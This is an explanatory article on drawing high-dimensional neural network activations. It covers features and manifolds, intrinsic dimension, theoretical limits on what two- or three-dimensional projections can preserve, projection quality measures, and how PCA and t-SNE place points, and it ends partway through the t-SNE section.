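# Drawing High-Dimensional Neural Activations for the Human Eye: Position, Colour, Depth and Motion

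## Activation spaces and why people draw them

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or text, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and computes a new list. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such programs, want to know what these intermediate lists contain, but each list has hundreds or thousands of numbers, too many for anyone to make sense of directly. They therefore draw each list as a dot on a screen and look for groups, lines and gaps among the dots. Some tools add colour, a third axis, a headset or movement. It is not obvious how much each of these adds to a flat picture, or how to find out.

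### From a layer to a cloud of points

*Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, by Rauber, Fadel and colleagues, uses a small image classifier with both a narrow layer and a wide one. The narrow layer has 64 filters, which are small detectors that slide across the image. At each position, a filter computes a weighted sum of the numbers beneath it, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. Each position therefore has 64 numbers, one per filter. A later layer has 4,096 artificial neurons that compute the same kind of sum, but each neuron uses the whole previous layer and produces one number for the entire image.

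An activation vector is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one input. The term also covers the list for a single image position, as in the 64-filter layer, or for a single token, the word or piece of a word that a language model processes as a unit. With each number as a coordinate, the vector is a point in activation space, which has 64 dimensions for the narrow layer and 4,096 for the wide one. Nobody can picture such a space, but its geometry is ordinary. The distance between two points is the square root of the summed squared differences between their coordinates, as on a map, but with 4,096 terms for the wide layer instead of two.

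One point alone is of little use, so researchers collect many. Rauber and colleagues used 2,000 test images, which gave them 2,000 points for each layer they examined. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) ran sets of 10,000 passages through Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 36 layers and 4,096 numbers per token, and kept the vector for the last word of each passage. Each set gave them a cloud of 10,000 points at every layer. The network's weights stay the same from one input to the next, so any structure in the cloud reflects how the network treats different inputs.

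### What the shape of the cloud can mean

The most common account puts meaning in directions. Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat properties of the input as directions in activation space, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the model as a sum:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Here h is the activation vector, each w is a feature direction, and each f is the strength of one property in this input, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. Most of the f's are zero for any given input. A French text about a dog is represented by the French vector plus the dog vector. In the textbook example from word vectors, which Chris Olah's *Visualizing Representations* (2015) repeats, the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen".

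The distance between vectors can also be meaningful. For each vector in their clouds, Osman and colleagues counted how many of its nearest neighbours came from the same final word. In the early and middle layers, nearly all did, so each word formed its own clump. By the last layers, the share had dropped to about 0.2 to 0.4 for the samples with the most varied vocabulary, still far above chance.

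Activations can also lie along curves and curved surfaces. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B sentences that differed in little except a day, an age, a temperature or a colour. The resulting vectors fell along smooth curves and surfaces with similar values side by side, and the days of the week formed a cycle. When they moved an activation vector step by step from the centre of the "Wednesday" points to the centre of the "Thursday" points, the model's output probabilities also shifted smoothly. This is better evidence than the drawing because it ties the shape to the model's behaviour.

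In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters since the last line break, which it needs to break lines at a fixed width. They averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150. The averages trace a twisting curve, and six dimensions hold 95% of its variance. Replacing the activation in only those six dimensions with the average for a different count was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

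These accounts overlap. Gurnee and colleagues also found ten features that each respond to a range of counts, with neighbouring ranges overlapping, so a chain of directions can describe the same curve. The difference still matters when drawing the cloud, because a straight line looks straight from almost any angle, while a curve that winds through six dimensions can appear to cross itself in a flat picture even if it never does in the data.

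### Why single coordinates are seldom enough

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave an early reason to doubt that reading the 4,096 numbers one at a time could replace drawing them. By the methods they used to judge what a unit responds to, random mixtures of units in the higher layers looked just as meaningful as single units. They suggested that the meaning lies in the space as a whole.

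Suppose, for example, that two features lie along two axes, so that the first coordinate is f₁ and the second is f₂. Rotating the space by 45 degrees changes the coordinates to (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and (f₂ − f₁)/√2. Each coordinate now responds to both features, although the distances between points are unchanged and the two feature directions are still at right angles.

In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions. If three feature directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, the reading along the first is f₁ − ½f₂ − ½f₃, where f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the strengths of the features. When only the second feature is present, at full strength, the reading is −½, and setting negative readings to zero removes the error. When the first two are both present at full strength, the reading is ½ instead of 1. The scheme works tolerably well when features are rare, but no coordinate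 belongs to a single feature.

The doubt about single coordinates does not apply to every activation space. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of numbers in Llama 3.1 8B that accounts for its choice between singular and plural verbs. About 200 individual neurons inside the model's feed-forward blocks were nearly enough. When they used the blocks' outputs instead, they needed sets about 100 times larger. They suggest that this is because each number inside a block passes separately through a nonlinear function, which gives the individual axes a special status, and the block's output then mixes them. The vectors that people usually plot are running sums of such outputs, so the case against reading their coordinates singly still looks sound.

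### Six numbers to stand for thousands

A projection makes a low-dimensional picture of the cloud by assigning each long vector a short one, usually of two numbers, in a way meant to preserve some chosen structure. A visual channel is a visible property of a mark that can represent a number or a category. For example, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested position, length, tilt, area, curvature, luminance and saturation in *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*.

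Position on a flat screen, colour and depth can together show at most six numbers from an activation vector: two for position, three for colour and one for depth. Colour is limited to three because the eye has three types of cone cell. *Formulae for generating standard and individual human cone spectral sensitivities* explains that the three cone responses fix a colour's place in a three-dimensional space. Two lights with the same three responses match, whatever their spectra. Six numbers are under 10% of a 64-number vector and about 0.15% of a 4,096-number one.

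Size, tilt and curvature could raise the total a little, but luminance and saturation are already counted in colour's three dimensions. Movement can show different numbers at different moments, but the viewer then has to remember them. Six is an upper limit on what the marks can show, and a viewer may take in less.

### How many dimensions the data really use

Activations are easier to draw than their number of coordinates suggests. A cable coiled up in a room occupies three dimensions, but one number, the distance along the cable, locates any point on it. The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of coordinates needed to describe where its points lie. The character counts studied by Gurnee and colleagues lie along a curve, so their intrinsic dimension is one, even though the curve spans six dimensions and the full vectors have many more.

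*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) describes three ways to estimate intrinsic dimension. One of them, a popular method, divides the distance from each point to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. If the points are spread evenly at that scale in d dimensions, the chance that this ratio exceeds x is x^(−d). Half the ratios should then fall below 2^(1/d), which is about 1.41 in two dimensions and only 1.035 in twenty. The method estimates d from the observed ratios.

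*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) gives peak estimates of about 19 to 22 dimensions for six language models whose spaces have 768 to 2,048. That is only 1 to 3% of the full space, but still more than three times the budget of six.

*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that the usual methods underestimate intrinsic dimension, and that the shortfall grows quickly with the true dimension. It also proves that nearly all network layers cannot raise the intrinsic dimension, because they stretch distances by no more than some fixed factor. Such a layer cannot turn a thread into a sheet, for example. Yet the estimates typically rise through the early layers before falling again, a pattern that Joshi and colleagues found across 28 models, so this hump cannot reflect the true intrinsic dimension.

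The choice of sample also matters. Osman and colleagues found that nouns appeared to have a higher intrinsic dimension than prepositions, but the order reversed when they matched the two groups for the number of distinct words and the number of occurrences of each word.

It would therefore be unwise to rely on any particular figure, but the answer does seem to depend heavily on which inputs go into the cloud. Six channels are very unlikely to be enough for ten thousand assorted sentences. They may well be enough for a set of inputs in which a single property varies, which is why the clean rings and curves come from experiments of that sort.

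### The case for looking, and the case against

The standard argument for drawing data comes from the statistician Francis Anscombe, who in 1973 constructed four small datasets now known as Anscombe's quartet. Each has eleven points. In all four, the mean of x is 9 and its variance is 11, the mean of y is 7.50, the correlation is 0.816, and the best-fitting line is y = 3 + 0.5x. Someone who saw only these statistics would take the four for the same data, but they look very different when plotted. The first is a loose scatter around a line, and the second is a smooth arch. In the third, ten points lie on a straight line and the eleventh is well off it. In the fourth, ten points share the same x, and a single distant point creates the whole correlation.

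In a similar case with activation vectors, Gurnee and colleagues could predict the character count from a weighted sum of the model's activations with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. The plot shows that the counts lie along a helix, although the natural guess from the R² alone is a straight line. A calculation could also have ruled out a straight line, since its variance would not spread over six dimensions, but somebody has to think of running it. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) quotes the statistician John Tukey on this point: "the picture-examining eye is the best finder we have of the wholly unanticipated." The paper's own examples include clusters of retracted papers in a map of abstracts, and plots that exposed wrong labels and duplicate samples.

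Critics reply that high-dimensional data are better analysed without pictures. De Bodt and colleagues report that some have compared two-dimensional plots to art or to reading tea leaves and want to abandon them. The plots inevitably distort the data, and a striking image is hard to forget even after someone has shown it to be an artefact. A computer can measure distances, find neighbours and test directions in all 4,096 dimensions.

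People who cite Anscombe's quartet as a reason to plot activations tend to overlook that his datasets had only two dimensions, so the plots showed everything. A projection of activation vectors is a summary, like a mean or a correlation. Quite different clouds of points can have the same projection, as when a ring seen edge-on looks like a line segment.

De Bodt and colleagues defend the plots more narrowly. They point out that clustering attracts less scorn, although it also depends on subjective choices and arguably distorts more, since it forces every point into a group. They want pictures to suggest hypotheses, which researchers then test by other means. That seems the right standard, and both studies of curves meet it, because the researchers intervened on the model as well as drawing its activations.

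### How the practice reached interpretability

Plots of hidden layers became fairly common in the first half of the 2010s, helped by t-SNE, a 2008 method that places near neighbours together. According to Rauber and colleagues, papers mostly used them as illustrations, to suggest that a model worked. In 2015 Olah instead used them to examine an English-to-French translation network, and was surprised that its sentence vectors grouped largely by the first word of the sentence. Olah also complained that a static plot of thousands of unlabelled dots is close to useless, and asked for a way to inspect any single point and a way to see the whole at once. In 2016 Rauber and colleagues studied the plots themselves, and in 2019 the Activation Atlas replaced the dots with generated images of what a vision network responds to. Plots made with PCA, t-SNE or the newer UMAP are now routine, and small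 projects such as ndisp experiment with colouring activation vectors by hand. Apple's open-source *Embedding Atlas* comes close to meeting both of Olah's requests. It finds and labels clusters automatically to give an overview, and draws millions of points in real time.

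## What must be lost in two or three dimensions, and how the loss is measured

Software can now draw millions of activation vectors at once, but it generally can't preserve all the distances between them in two or three dimensions. In two dimensions, even four points can be impossible to place accurately, for example when all four are the same distance from each other.

### Points at equal distances

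In a plane, at most three points can all be the same distance from one another. They form an equilateral triangle, and the only point in the plane equally far from all three is the triangle's centre, which is 0.58 of a side from each corner. In three dimensions, a fourth point can sit above the centre, a full side away from each corner, to form a tetrahedron. A fifth point needs a fourth dimension. In general, a space of n dimensions can hold at most n + 1 equidistant points, so a 4,096-dimensional activation space can hold 4,097.

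Any flat picture of four equidistant points badly distorts their distances. Among any four points in a plane, some three form an angle of at least 90 degrees, so the longest of the six distances is at least √2 (about 1.41) times the shortest. A square achieves this minimum, but it still shows four close pairs and two distant ones, a difference that does not exist in the data.

Nearly equal distances are common in high-dimensional data. The squared distance between two points is a sum with one term per coordinate. If the N coordinates vary independently and by similar amounts, the average of this sum grows in proportion to N, while its standard deviation grows only as √N, because large and small terms partly cancel. For normally distributed coordinates, the standard deviation of the distance is about 52% of its average in two dimensions, 16% in 20 and 1.1% in 4,096.

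One test set in *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots* (Ros, Arleo and Paulovich, 2026) consists of 5,000 random points inside a 200-dimensional ball of radius 1. Less than a billionth of the ball's volume lies within 0.9 of the centre, so practically every point is near the surface, and two random points are about 1.41 apart, give or take 0.05. Ros and colleagues drew the set with multidimensional scaling, which tries to match the original distances, and got a disc that is denser towards the rim. A plane can hold at most three equidistant points, so the disc is a reasonable compromise for 5,000 nearly equidistant ones, but which dots end up side by side is mostly an accident of the fitting.

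Activation vectors are a milder case. Their coordinates are correlated, so the N that matters is closer to their intrinsic dimension. Estimates put this at around 20 for language models, which is probably too low. In 20 dimensions, near and far points are still clearly distinguishable, so we can measure how much of that difference a picture keeps.

### What the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma allows

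The best-known positive result is the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, quote a version with explicit constants. For any n points and any tolerance ε up to ½, there is a map into k dimensions that changes every squared distance by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, provided that

k ≥ 12 ln n / ε²

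The lemma's formula does not include the original number of dimensions. For 10,000 points, 443 dimensions are enough at a tolerance of 50%, and 2,764 at 20%. At 10%, the formula gives about 11,000, more than the 4,096 in the original activation vectors. The constant 12 may be larger than necessary, but in the worst case, preserving distances almost exactly requires a number of dimensions that grows with log n. The lemma is therefore useful for compressing data to hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but not for drawing it in two.

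It does not protect the order of distances either. If two distances differ by 1% and the map can change their squares by 10%, the nearer point may become the farther one. Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and Luo (2026), in *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch*, studied order using statements of the form "i is closer to j than to k". Placing the points at random along a line makes half of such statements true. They proved that for every D from 240 upwards, some sets of statements can be satisfied completely in D dimensions, but no arrangement in fewer than some fixed fraction of D dimensions satisfies much more than half of them.

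In their proof, they pick a number of triplets proportional to D × n and choose the answer to each at random. Points in D dimensions have enough freedom to fit all the answers. Points in far fewer dimensions have too few coordinates, and random answers have no pattern that would make up for the shortage. Real data are more regular, and Arvanitakis and colleagues cite experiments on six text encoders and 26 tasks in which removing a random half of the dimensions lowered performance by less than 10%. Performance fell steeply only when about 90% were gone. A flat plot of 4,096-dimensional vectors removes 99.95% of the dimensions, although the two that a projection keeps are far better than two picked at random.

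### False neighbours and missing neighbours

Most people who plot activations would give up exact distances if the picture got the neighbours right. It can get them wrong in two ways. False neighbours are close in the picture but far apart in the data, and missing neighbours are close in the data but far apart in the picture.

Another test set from Ros and colleagues illustrates both false and missing neighbours. It has 1,000 points spread over five faces of a hollow cube, like a box without a lid. Their PCA projection shows the box from directly above, so the four walls collapse into the outline of a square, and points from the top and bottom of a wall become false neighbours. At one of its settings, t-SNE instead cuts the box along some edges and unfolds it, so points on either side of a cut become missing neighbours.

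Lui, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Dimensionality Reduction has Quantifiable Imperfections* that some such loss is unavoidable, using two terms borrowed from search engines. Precision is the share of a point's neighbours in the picture that are also its neighbours in the original data. Recall is the share of its original neighbours that remain its neighbours in the picture. Perfect recall at every scale requires a continuous map, one that never tears the data. For a continuous map, perfect precision requires that no two data points land on the same spot. An old theorem in topology shows that a map to a lower dimension cannot meet both requirements. Every projection to fewer dimensions than the data intrinsically has must therefore tear or overlap somewhere in every region of the data.

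Lui and colleagues also showed how fast precision can fall. For any continuous map, precision is below a certain bound somewhere in the picture. Other things being equal, each further dimension removed multiplies this bound by at most the ratio of the neighbourhood's radius to the radius of the whole cloud. If that ratio is a tenth, going from 20 dimensions to two lowers the bound by a factor of at least 10^18. The bound compares volumes, so it does not imply that virtually every neighbour in a real plot is false. Among 10,000 points scattered through a 20-dimensional ball, there would almost certainly be no pair within a tenth of the ball's radius of each other. In real plots, the loss still depends on the intrinsic dimension, not on the number of coordinates.

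### How many dimensions a neighbour graph needs

Snoeck and colleagues asked the question in a form that ignores distances almost entirely. They start from a neighbour graph, in which each pair of points either is linked or is not. A drawing α-preserves the graph if there is a radius r such that

- any two neighbours are less than r apart, and
- any two non-neighbours are at least αr apart.

When α is 1, anyone can recover the graph from the drawing by linking all dots closer than r. When α is ½, non-neighbours may be as close as r/2, so some can be closer together than neighbours are. This test is very lenient, because for any α below 1, points that are all nearly the same distance apart pass it for every possible graph. When α is 2 or more, the test is almost always impossible to pass. If A and C are both neighbours of B, they are less than 2r apart, but the test requires them to be at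 least 2r apart if they are not neighbours of each other.

The main obstacle is easiest to see in a star graph, in which one hub is linked to many leaves and the leaves are not linked to each other. Stars arise easily, for example from many equidistant points and their average. The average is the hub and the points are the leaves, because the average is only 0.71 times as far from each point as the points are from one another.

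In a drawing, all the leaves must lie within r of the hub but at least αr from each other. When α is 1, any two leaves must be more than 60 degrees apart as seen from the hub, so a flat picture has room for five. A third axis raises the number to twelve, at the corners of an icosahedron. For d dimensions, imagine a ball of radius αr/2 around each leaf. These balls do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius r + αr/2 around the hub. Comparing volumes gives

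number of leaves ≤ (1 + 2/α)^d

A star with 10,000 leaves therefore needs at least nine dimensions when α is 1, since 3⁸ is only 6,561.

Snoeck and colleagues extended this packing argument to any graph and any notion of distance. Points that are all neighbours of one another can share a spot, so they count P, the smallest number of such groups that make up the graph. They also use the diameter Δ, the most steps needed to get from one point to another along the links. The doubling dimension is then at least log P / log(4Δ/α). Doubling dimension is the smallest whole number d such that 2^d balls of half the radius can always cover a ball. The plane has doubling dimension 3 because four half-size discs cannot cover a disc but eight can.

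For nearly all graphs on n points, once n is at least 82, the diameter is at most 2 and P is at least √n/2. With α = 1, the bound is then log(√n/2) / log 8. This exceeds 3 only when √n/2 is greater than 8³, so n must be greater than 4 × 8⁶, or about a million. Below that size, the general theorem does not rule out a three-dimensional picture.

The result for ordinary Euclidean distance, where α is 1, is much more restrictive. All but a fraction 2^(−n) of the graphs on n points need at least n/15 − ¼ dimensions, which strengthens a 1989 result by Reiterman, Rödl and Šiňajová. For 100 points the bound is 6.4, so a typical graph needs at least seven dimensions. Two dimensions are too few for a typical graph with 34 or more points, and three are too few with 49 or more.

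The proof works by counting. A hundred points form 4,950 pairs, so there are 2^4,950 possible graphs, and each needs a different drawing. A flat picture of the points has 200 coordinates, and the proof's formula limits it to about 2^1,814 different neighbour graphs. A third axis raises the limit to about 2^2,546, which is far higher but still leaves out almost every possible graph.

### Whether this applies to activations

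In the "typical" graph of these theorems, a coin flip decides each link, so each of the 100 points has about 50 neighbours, and almost any two points have a neighbour in common. In the neighbour graph of a set of activation vectors, by contrast, each point might have links to its 15 nearest points, and many of those are neighbours of one another. The theorems therefore don't show that neighbour plots of activations are hopeless.

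Snoeck and colleagues also considered sparse graphs, in which every point has the same small number of neighbours. For these graphs, the Euclidean requirement falls from a multiple of n to a multiple of log n. Snoeck and colleagues' general lower bound still grows with n, but very slowly. With 16 neighbours per point and α = 1, it exceeds 3 only above about 19 million points. However, these graphs are still random, and their links join points regardless of where they lie.

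Schibler, Suri and Xue (2025), in *Embedding Graphs as Euclidean kNN-Graphs*, studied a problem closer to real practice. They asked which graphs can be made by linking each of n points in d dimensions to its k nearest points. Two conditions are necessary. No point can be among the k nearest of more than a fixed number of others. It must also be possible to split the graph into two halves by cutting only about n^(1 − 1/d) links, up to a constant factor that depends on k and d.

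For 10,000 points, n^(1 − 1/d) is 100 in the plane, 464 in ordinary space and about 6,300 in 20 dimensions. A cloud that fills 20 dimensions evenly has thousands of links between any two halves, but a flat picture has room for something like a hundred, so the rest must become missing neighbours. Data on a gently curved sheet avoid this loss, even if the sheet sits in a space of 4,096 dimensions. This seems the most relevant of the theoretical results for anyone plotting activations, because it ties the damage to the data's own dimension and does not assume that the links are random. It also suggests that adding a third axis helps modestly.

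Deciding whether a given graph has a perfect flat drawing is NP-hard, so no fast method is known and probably none exists. If a perfect drawing does exist, Schibler and colleagues' algorithm can find, in reasonable time, a drawing that gets any chosen share of the links right, short of all of them. *Dimension-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Contrastive Embeddings for Triplets, Terminals & Top-k Nearest Neighbors* (2023) proves that keeping each point's k nearest neighbours in the correct order requires a dimension that grows at least in proportion to k in the worst case.

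Clusters are easier to preserve than neighbours, up to a point. Snoeck and colleagues generated random graphs with planted clusters, where links are more likely within a cluster than between clusters. If all members of a cluster are neighbours, a drawing can collapse the cluster to a single dot. In that case, for α up to 1, their lower bound on the number of dimensions depends only on the number of clusters. For ten equal clusters the bound is below one, so it does not rule out a drawing in two or three dimensions. If some links within the clusters are missing, the bound again includes a term that grows with log n.

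For α above 1, the required dimension grows with log n even for perfect clusters. Members of the same cluster have different links to the outside, so the drawing must keep them apart to maintain a clear gap between neighbours and non-neighbours. A plot can therefore show the right clusters but the wrong neighbours within them. Snoeck and colleagues use this distinction to reconcile their results with a theorem that t-SNE correctly displays well-separated clusters.

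They leave open what share of a dataset's neighbourhoods a flat picture could preserve. For now, the only way to find out is to draw the picture and measure it.

### Stress, trustworthiness and continuity

Stress measures the damage to distances. As *Improving multidimensional projection quality with user-specific metrics and optimal scaling* (2024) defines it,

stress = √( Σ (d_ij − d′_ij)² / Σ d_ij² )

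where d_ij is the distance between points i and j in the data, d′_ij is their distance in the picture, and the sums run over all pairs. For the four equidistant points drawn as a square, with distances of 1 in the data, the best choice of side is 0.85 and the stress is 0.17. Enlarging the square until its sides are 1 raises the stress to 0.24, although the picture looks the same. For this reason many researchers use a version that corrects for scale.

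Trustworthiness measures false neighbours. Choose a neighbourhood size k. For each point i, let U_k(i) be the set of points that are among its k nearest in the picture but not in the data, and let r(i, j) be the rank of j among i's neighbours in the data, with 1 for the nearest. *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (2023) gives the formula for N points:

T(k) = 1 − [2 / (Nk(2N − 3k − 1))] × Σ_i Σ_{j in U_k(i)} (r(i, j) − k)

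The penalty for each false neighbour grows with its distance rank in the data, and the factor in front of the sum scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. Continuity has the same form but sums over missing neighbours, the points that are among the k nearest in the data but not in the picture, and uses their ranks in the picture.

Six points are enough to show how the score behaves. A, B and C lie on an upper shelf at positions 0, 4 and 10, and D, E and F lie on a lower shelf at positions 1, 9 and 12. The shelves are 20 units apart, so each point is closer to everything on its own shelf than to anything on the other. If we ignore height and draw all six on a single line, they appear in the order A, D, B, E, C, F.

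With k = 1, the nearest point to A on the line is D, which is only third nearest in the data, after B and C. The excess, r − k, is therefore 3 − 1 = 2. Each of the other five points also has an excess of 2, because its nearest neighbour on the line comes from the wrong shelf and is third nearest in the data. The excesses add up to 12. The factor in front is 2/(6 × 1 × 8) = 1/24, so trustworthiness is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. For continuity, the true nearest neighbours of A to F have ranks 2, 2, 3, 3, 2 and 2 on the line. Their excesses add up to 8, so continuity is 1 − 8/24 = 0.67. Both scores are middling, even though every nearest neighbour in the picture is wrong.

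With more points the scores become much more flattering. If f is the share of drawn neighbours that are false and e is their average excess rank, the formula simplifies to

T(k) = 1 − 2fe / (2N − 3k − 1)

Suppose all 15 neighbours shown for every point in a plot of 2,000 points are false, but their average true rank is 30. Then f is 1, e is 15 and trustworthiness is 0.992. With 10,000 points and the same errors, trustworthiness rises to 0.9985. A score of 0.99 may therefore mean that nearly all the neighbours are right, or that all are wrong but come from roughly the right part of the cloud.

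Counting neighbours directly is harder to misread. Comparing a point's k nearest neighbours in the picture with its k nearest in the data gives equal precision and recall, because both lists have the same length. Precision and recall are both zero in the shelf example. Jaccard similarity, a related measure, is the number of points on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, use precision and recall for a different purpose. They apply them to the neighbour graph that methods such as t-SNE and UMAP build before placing any dots, and count a link as correct if it joins two points with the same label. If an expected cluster is missing from the plot, this shows whether the graph already lacked it or the placement lost it. They also complain, reasonably, that nobody knows what a stress of 0.2 means for a single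 picture, or whether the k in trustworthiness should match the neighbourhood size that the projection method used.

### What a good score leaves unmeasured

In *Necessary but not Sufficient*, Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2025) tried to make bad plots that score well on quality measures. They trained one neural network to predict a quality score from a point's position, and another to move the points to raise the predicted score. Starting from a t-SNE plot of human activity data, they produced plots in which the dots pile up towards a corner and the classes overlap. Trustworthiness fell by only 0.02 when they targeted it, and continuity by only 0.01 when they targeted that. When they targeted Jaccard similarity, it fell by almost 0.2 and the plot stayed closest to normal, so it is harder for a bad plot to score well on this measure.

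In *What is a good projection*, Telea (2025) gives scores for one such pair of plots. The original t-SNE plot has a trustworthiness of 0.99 and a Jaccard similarity of 0.37, while the fooled version has 0.98 and 0.13. Even in the original plot, at most 54% of the drawn neighbours are true ones, if both lists of neighbours have the same length. Machado and colleagues conclude that a low score is a good reason to reject a picture, but a high score is not enough to accept one.

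A misleading drawing can score well without anyone cheating. Ros, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, scattered 3,000 points evenly over an almost perfectly flat square, which any method ought to be able to draw. PCA drew it without visible error. At its default setting, t-SNE broke the square into clumps with empty space between them, yet still scored 0.9999 for trustworthiness and 0.0196 for stress. Both scores are nearly perfect because the points moved only a little. But small movements in a consistent pattern are enough to open a gap, and people look for gaps when they search for clusters.

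Their remedy, later refined into the Gap Index, measures the empty space. It joins the dots into a mesh of triangles and compares each triangle's share of the total area in the picture with the share that the same three points have in the data. The index averages the mismatches, giving more weight to large triangles, and runs from 0 for a perfect picture to 1. An earlier version gave 0.001 for the PCA picture of the square and 0.776 for the t-SNE one. Colouring the triangles also shows where the picture has stretched or squeezed the data, which is more useful than a single number for judging a particular gap.

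Ros and colleagues acknowledge that when distances in the data are nearly equal, all the triangles have nearly the same area, and the Gap Index mostly reflects how unevenly the dots are spread in the picture. The index should work best for data of low intrinsic dimension.

No single score measures every kind of loss. *Unveiling High-dimensional Backstage* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 133 papers on unreliable projections, recommends choosing the measure to suit the task. For example, someone looking for clusters needs a measure that compares clusters. For a plot of activations, readers would learn far more from the share of true neighbours at a stated k, together with a map of the distorted gaps, than from a trustworthiness score of 0.99.

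Even a perfect score would show only that the plot matches distances in activation space. Those distances usually give every coordinate the same weight, whether or not later layers use it. A plot could reproduce them exactly and still mostly show differences that hardly affect the network's output.

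## How projection methods decide where each point goes

PCA, t-SNE and UMAP all take a table with one activation vector per row and return two or three coordinates for each row. They are designed to preserve different properties of the data, so a gap between two groups of dots may reflect the data in a PCA plot but be largely a by-product of the method in a t-SNE plot of the same vectors.

### PCA

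PCA dates from the early 20th century and looks for the directions in which the cloud is widest. It first subtracts the average vector m from every row, which centres the cloud on zero. It then computes the covariance matrix, a table of how much each coordinate varies and how strongly each pair varies together, and finds the eigenvectors of that matrix. The first eigenvector, u₁, points along the widest direction, and the second, u₂, along the widest direction at right angles to the first. A vector x lands at

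z₁ = u₁ · (x − m), z₂ = u₂ · (x − m)

If s₁² is the variance along u₁, s₂² the variance along u₂, and so on for all D dimensions, the explained variance of a flat picture is

(s₁² + s₂²) / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s_D²)

Suppose three coordinates each have variance 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.8. The variances along the three eigenvectors are 2.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The first eigenvector weights the coordinates equally and accounts for 2.6/3, or 87%, of the variance. The second brings the total to 93%, so a two-dimensional plot loses only about 7% of the variance.

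The first two components often explain less of the variance in real data. When de Bodt and colleagues plotted 23,800 cells from the mouse brain, these components explained 49.1% of the variance. They explained 6.6% for 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs that a language model had turned into vectors of 768 numbers. A plot preserves the same percentage of the total squared distance between all pairs of points, so distances in the Wikipedia plot shrink to roughly a quarter of their true length.

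Dropping coordinates can shorten a distance but never lengthen it, so two dots that are far apart in a PCA plot are at least that far apart in the data. Dots that overlap, however, may be far apart along a later component. In a plot of 3,450 human genotypes, de Bodt and colleagues found that one group overlapped others in two dimensions but was clearly separate along the third component.

An empty region in a PCA plot means that no vector in the sample has those values on the two plotted components. A cluster's width is its true spread in those two directions, provided that both axes use the same scale. Each axis has a definite meaning because it is a weighted sum of the original coordinates, and anyone can look up the weights.

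### t-SNE

t-SNE gives up most distances in order to keep each point's neighbours. van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, built it in three steps. The first converts the distances d_ij from a point i into probabilities:

p(j|i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

t-SNE first computes p(j|i), the chance of picking point j in a random draw that favours points near i, according to a bell curve of width σ_i. It chooses a separate width for each point so that all points have the same perplexity, which the user sets, typically between 5 and 50. Perplexity is 2^H, where H is the entropy of the point's probabilities in bits. A point whose probability is spread equally over 30 others has a perplexity of 30, so perplexity works as a soft count of neighbours. t-SNE then averages p(j|i) and p(i|j) and divides by the number of points, n, to get one affinity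 per pair, p_ij = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n.

The second step defines affinities for the picture, using a different curve. If D_ij is the distance between two dots, then

q_ij = (1 + D_ij²)⁻¹ / Σ_{k≠l} (1 + D_kl²)⁻¹

In the third step, the algorithm moves the dots to make the q's resemble the p's, by minimising the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij)

Because p_ij multiplies each logarithm, the penalty is large when true neighbours end up far apart. It is much smaller when two unrelated points end up side by side, since this only wastes part of the q's fixed total of 1.

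t-SNE uses a different curve for the picture to deal with crowding. In ten dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 1,024, but in a plane it multiplies the area by only four. A flat picture therefore has far too little room for the points at a moderate distance. The curve for the picture falls off more slowly than the bell curve, so the same affinity corresponds to a larger distance. If σ_i is 1 and we ignore the denominators, distances of 1, 2 and 3 in the data correspond to 0.8, 2.5 and 9.4 in the picture. Tripling the distance from 1 to 3 in the data thus multiplies the distance in the picture by almost twelve. Much of the white space around t-SNE clusters comes from this stretching.

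van der Maaten and Hinton started with the dots in a tiny random blob and took 1,000 steps of gradient descent. The force between two dots is proportional to

(p_ij − q_ij)(y_i − y_j) / (1 + D_ij²)

where y_i and y_j are their positions. It pulls the dots together when p_ij is larger than q_ij and pushes them apart when it is smaller. For the first 50 steps they multiplied every p_ij by 4, a trick called early exaggeration. This draws neighbours into tight clumps with empty space between them, so that whole clumps can move past one another before the picture settles.

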